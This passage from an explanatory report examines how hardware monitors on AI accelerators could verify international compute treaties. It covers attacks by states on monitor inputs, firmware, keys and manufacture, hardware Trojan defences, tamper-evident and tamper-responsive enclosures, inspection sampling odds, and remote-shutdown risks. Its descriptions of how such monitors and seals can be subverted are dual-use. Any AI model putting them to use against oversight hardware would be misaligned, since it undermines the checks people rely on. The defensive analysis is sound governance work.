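An operator that installs a monitor has possession of it, and can open the server, buy spare units to practise on and spend years looking for a flaw. A government could also have state laboratories take the chips apart or order a factory to change them during manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges for governance hardware.

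Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt attackers. A covert attacker wants to keep looking compliant, so the risk of exposure can deter it. An overt attacker, such as a state that has decided to leave a treaty and remove the monitors from its chips, accepts exposure. Evidence of tampering won't stop it, so the hardware would have to disable the accelerator when someone attacks the monitor.

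The risks differ in which part of the monitor the Prover corrupts and in how much one successful attack achieves.

| Target | Example | Reach of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | False memory readings reach an honest monitor | One chip or server, if the attack needs physical access |
| Logic or firmware | Altered firmware ignores writes to the weights | Every monitor that accepts the same firmware |
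| Keys | The Prover copies a signing key and forges reports | One device, if each has its own key |
| Reports | The Prover withholds an alarm | The period that the report covers |
| Manufacture | A hidden circuit turns off the alarm | Every chip from the altered batch |

Attacks that need no physical access are especially dangerous because the Prover can repeat them across a whole cluster at little cost. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the monitor to be secure against these attacks, but only resistant to attacks that involve opening the hardware.

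### Inputs and firmware

Putting the monitor on the same die as the accelerator protects its inputs, because signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to alter than signals on a circuit board. This placement also makes it harder to divert accelerators from the factory before anyone has fitted a monitor. Petrie and Aarne suggest making such a monitor a self-contained block whose design the manufacturer could publish, so that it is easier to audit.

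A monitor added to an accelerator later is easier to detach or feed false data than one built in. The Verifier can compare the monitor's readings with independent measurements, such as power use and network traffic, so that the Prover has to falsify all of them consistently. Neither building the monitor in nor comparing its readings helps if data bypass it.

Secure boot stops the monitor from running unsigned firmware, and rollback protection blocks old versions, which may have known flaws. Both can fail under physical attack. On some chips, disturbing the power supply during startup can make an invalid signature pass. Designers counter this by repeating the check and comparing the results.

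A valid signature shows who approved the firmware but does not prove that it works as claimed. Manufacturers normally sign their own updates, which a state that distrusts the manufacturer's government would find hard to accept. Petrie and Aarne propose that a monitor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. With five parties and a threshold of four, three parties acting together could not impose an update, but any two could block one, including an urgent security fix.

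The threshold can vary with the type of update. Petrie and Aarne would let a smaller majority adjust a setting within an agreed range but require a larger one to replace the whole system. An update that changes who signs future updates should need at least as many signatures as any other.

### Errors in the monitor's own state

An attacker who changes a few bits of a monitor's counters, thresholds or settings might stop it from raising alarms. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *BARE-AI* that this state is much easier to protect than the model. Their monitor looks for attacks that flip bits in a neural network's weights. The weights fill large external memories, where repeated access to one row of cells can disturb neighbouring rows. The monitor's state takes up only a few kilobytes and stays on the die, in a type of memory that does not have this weakness.

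The monitor's state takes up only a few kilobytes, so strong protection adds little overhead. An error-correcting code that repairs one flipped bit in every 64 and detects two would increase that memory by 12.5%. Rahaman and colleagues also consider building three copies of the monitor's small neural network and taking a majority vote. The two extra copies would occupy 0.086 square millimetres, less than 4% of the smallest accelerator they considered. The monitor could also regularly compare a hash of its settings with one in permanent on-chip storage.

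The overhead estimates come from a 28-nanometre circuit design, but Rahaman and colleagues tested detection only by imitating the monitor in software on a GPU. They also assume that the attacker cannot probe the die, take over the trusted firmware or insert a Trojan during manufacture, though a Prover might do any of these. Error-correcting codes repair accidental or crude changes, but an attacker who can write to the monitor's memory can also write a matching code.

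*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a single fault can do by simulating about 453,000 faults in hardware detectors that use performance counters to recognise malware. One detector, a decision tree, normally caught 97.0% of malware. Only 3.9% of its possible faults lowered that rate by five percentage points or more, but the worst lowered it to 36.9%. A simpler detector, which added up weighted readings, had only 25 possible faults. Seven of them lowered its detection rate by at least five points, and flipping a single bit could make it miss all malware.

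These results favour designs that do not depend on any single part. In almost every design where ten detectors voted with equal weight, no single fault had a serious effect. Protecting only the most important parts of the decision tree would take less chip area. Correcting faults in 16 of its 115 parts would reduce the worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and would add an estimated 35% to the detector's area. This estimate assumes perfect correction, and nobody has tested it on a physical chip. A Prover might also cause several faults at once.

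About half the faults in the decision tree made no measurable difference to its overall accuracy, but Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues warn that such faults can still change how a detector treats particular kinds of malware. Similarly, a Verifier that tested its monitor only with ordinary training could miss a fault that affected low-rank adaptation. Duplicating a part and comparing the copies would expose many of these faults. Detecting damage may be enough for verification, because the Verifier can treat the chip as unmonitored until someone has inspected it.

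### Trojans and altered chips

A hardware Trojan could switch off the monitor's alarms permanently or only when a secret signal arrived. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) describes a defence for chips made in factories the designer doesn't trust. Extra circuits predict a few check bits for each result, and a checker compares them with check bits calculated from the actual result.

An attacker who knew how the circuits calculated the check bits could change the outputs without being detected. For example, if one check bit records whether outputs 1 and 2 contain an odd or even number of ones, a Trojan that flipped both outputs would leave that bit unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore choose at random which outputs each check bit covers, and hide the choice from the factory by using small switches that are set after manufacture.

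The alarm also needs protection, because a Trojan could hold a simple alarm wire at "no attack". In TPAD, the alarm wires carry a constantly changing sequence as long as every check passes. A separate chip from a trusted factory generates the same sequence and raises the alarm if the two differ, so cutting or freezing the wires would also trigger it.

On a data-compression circuit, TPAD added 7.4% to the chip area and detected 99.998% of simple attacks, which do not require detailed knowledge of the design. On the OpenRISC processor, it detected 87.5% to 99.6% of them but more than doubled the area. Such an increase would be far too large for a whole accelerator but could be acceptable for a small monitor. TPAD cannot detect a Trojan that leaks data by radio or through changes in power use while leaving the results correct.

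Wu and colleagues also assume that someone trustworthy writes the original design and assembles the system. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who does this and who sets the switches. A Prover that knew the switch settings could design a Trojan to avoid the checks, but it might not want the Verifier to load secret settings into a chip that handles the Prover's models.

Inspectors can also take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. If 1% of a large batch has altered monitors, destroying 300 chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the Prover altered only ten of 100,000 chips, the chance would be 3%. But ten chips are too few for a large training run, so sampling works better here than in a case like protecting a single military computer.

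But the inspectors have to recognise the alteration. Some Trojans change only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which is hard to detect without removing the chip's layers one by one. Non-destructive checks during manufacture may help. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) includes one described by IBM's Effendi Leobandung.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. This protects against a false verdict from one processor, but not against a processor that leaks secrets, and three processors give attackers more places to hide a leak. Another option is an FPGA. Its regular structure may make it easier to inspect, and the factory can't know in advance what function it will perform. But Wu and colleagues cite estimates that FPGAs need 17 to 27 times the area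 of purpose-built circuits. They also note that an FPGA's input and output circuits are still vulnerable to Trojans.

### Enclosures that show or respond to tampering

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the monitor and the hardware it observes. Tamper-evident enclosures show visible signs if someone opens them. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock cameras to detect tampering, and most data centres have the cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to open a large share of a data centre's enclosures without anyone noticing.

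Tamper-responsive enclosures react while an attack is under way. A fine conductive mesh surrounds the hardware, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Damage to the mesh changes the readings, and the enclosure then erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator. The enclosure needs a battery to keep working when someone cuts the power.

A physically unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a physical object, such as the mesh in the enclosure wall. Opening the enclosure damages the mesh and changes the key, so the monitor can no longer sign valid reports. This works without a battery and leaves no permanent copy of the key for an attacker to scan. However, the key is briefly present on the chip's internal wiring while the monitor uses it, and generating it may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

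Each monitor should also send an "all OK" signal on a fixed schedule. The Verifier can then investigate any accelerator whose monitor stops sending it, so the Prover gains little by destroying a monitor or blocking its alarm.

Cooling makes all these enclosures harder to build. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one that also surrounds the cooler has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the inside, or using a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

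Repairs are a problem for larger enclosures. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing attention in a year, the chance that at least one would need it would be 34% in an enclosure of eight and 97% in an enclosure of 72. Operators could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. This is easier in a rack such as the NVL72, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Otherwise, inspectors would have to attend the repairs. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 14 repairs a day.

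### Why evidence of tampering may be enough for a treaty

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, although doing so with publicly known methods is very difficult. As of April 2025, four devices had the highest rating under the American security standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, but little was publicly known about how they worked, and researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional enclosure.

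That cost matters because the Prover has to tamper with many chips. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s. If each has its own enclosure, and each break-in has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving signs that inspectors later find, the Prover would have a 96% chance of getting caught. With one enclosure for every 72 GPUs, it would need to open only 45, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Large enclosures are easier to build and cool, but they make the Prover much less likely to get caught.

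The calculation assumes that each break-in is an independent risk. A state that could open one enclosure without leaving traces could probably open them all. It would still have to keep a large operation secret, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs of such efforts.

Inspectors also have to find the evidence in time. A cluster of 16,000 H100s can pass the European threshold between two monthly inspections, so they might discover the tampering only after the Prover had finished training a model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. Evidence of tampering therefore serves mainly as a deterrent. It is enough for verification if the Prover values the agreement, or fears the consequences of exposure, more than it wants the model.

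### Whether both parties can trust one processor

Most of these defences are meant to produce a processor that both parties accept. Petrie and Aarne think this is possible because a guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator. It also doesn't need to be especially fast, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Each party could then study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

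Cankaya and colleagues are sceptical, citing *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). This survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Possible attacks include malicious circuits from an outside supplier, changes to a few transistors, and replacing the whole die inside its package. Software updates cannot fix any of these once the chip is in use.

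The Secure Gateway Device avoids the problem by letting each party rely on its own equipment and check the output through optical splitters. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are simple optical parts with no processor.

Supporters of a shared processor can reply that Ilhan and colleagues' survey does not reject trusted chips but recommends combining several defences, and that Petrie and Aarne's plan already combines open designs, sampled scans and duplicate processors. But the survey doesn't establish that this combination would stop a state, and nobody has tested it against one. Cankaya and colleagues agree that transparent design and supply chains could add protection, but they don't want the whole system to depend on these measures.

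Taps need guards on every other route out of the building and a protected facility to replay the work. The Verifier has to trust that facility's answers, and the Prover has to trust it with model weights. The facility therefore has the same trust problem, but a small site that both parties guard is easier to protect than 100,000 accelerators.

A bus monitor inside the accelerator cannot avoid the problem this way, because neither party can attach its own splitter to the wiring between a processor and its HBM. Both have to rely on circuits from the same factory. For an agreement that has to start soon, it is safer to rely mainly on taps. On-chip monitors could then add detail about internal traffic, and verification would depend less on any one of them.

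### Spying and remote shutdown

The Prover may be as worried about the monitor as the Verifier is about tampering, because a monitor with access to memory could copy model weights, training data or users' conversations. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity.

Limiting the monitor's output to a signed result reduces this risk, and the Prover could copy the traffic on the output line to check that the monitor sends nothing else. If each of 100,000 monitors sent one kilobyte a day, sending out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights in their reports would take about 22 years. A description of the model's structure could still fit into a single report. Some digital signatures include a random number, which a compromised monitor could replace with stolen data, so the two parties would have to generate those numbers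 jointly or use a signature scheme without them.

A monitor that can disable chips is a greater threat to a state than one that only reports. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that an accelerator must renew regularly to keep working. These can be used to enforce new rules, but whoever controls the licences can shut down the cluster. Requiring several signatures would stop one government from imposing restrictions alone, but the other governments could still withhold renewal together.

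To limit this power, the chips could have a minimum level of performance that no update could remove. Petrie and Aarne think the right level is hard to choose, because a generous minimum would weaken enforcement and a very low one would reassure nobody. If the minimum version had a security flaw, no one could fix it without the operator's agreement.

Tamper-responsive enclosures could also destroy an expensive chip by mistake. A treaty that needs only verification can avoid these risks by using tamper-evident enclosures, signed reports and voluntary updates. Each report would include the version of the rules the monitor had applied, and the Verifier could reject reports from outdated versions.

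### When the monitor is no longer trusted

Barnett notes that a high enough perceived risk of subversion could undermine verification between states, even if nobody had subverted a monitor. If the doubts concerned only one type of monitor, the Verifier could rely more heavily on network taps, external power measurements and limits on bandwidth between groups of chips. If they extended further, Barnett sees two more costly options.

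The Prover could let the Verifier see all the work on its chips. Inspectors could then examine the code and data directly, but this would sacrifice the secrecy that on-chip monitors are supposed to preserve. They would still need to confirm that nothing was missing, for example by taking random memory snapshots or recomputing the work on their own hardware.

As a last resort, the Prover could switch off or disconnect its chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would be much easier to check than any declaration about a running cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at their 700-watt limit draws 70 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide from someone with access to the electricity supply. But switching off the chips would also end permitted uses, including the inference services that pay for the data centre. Barnett considers successful attacks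 on monitoring reversible, so in principle the parties could replace the compromised monitors and turn the chips back on.
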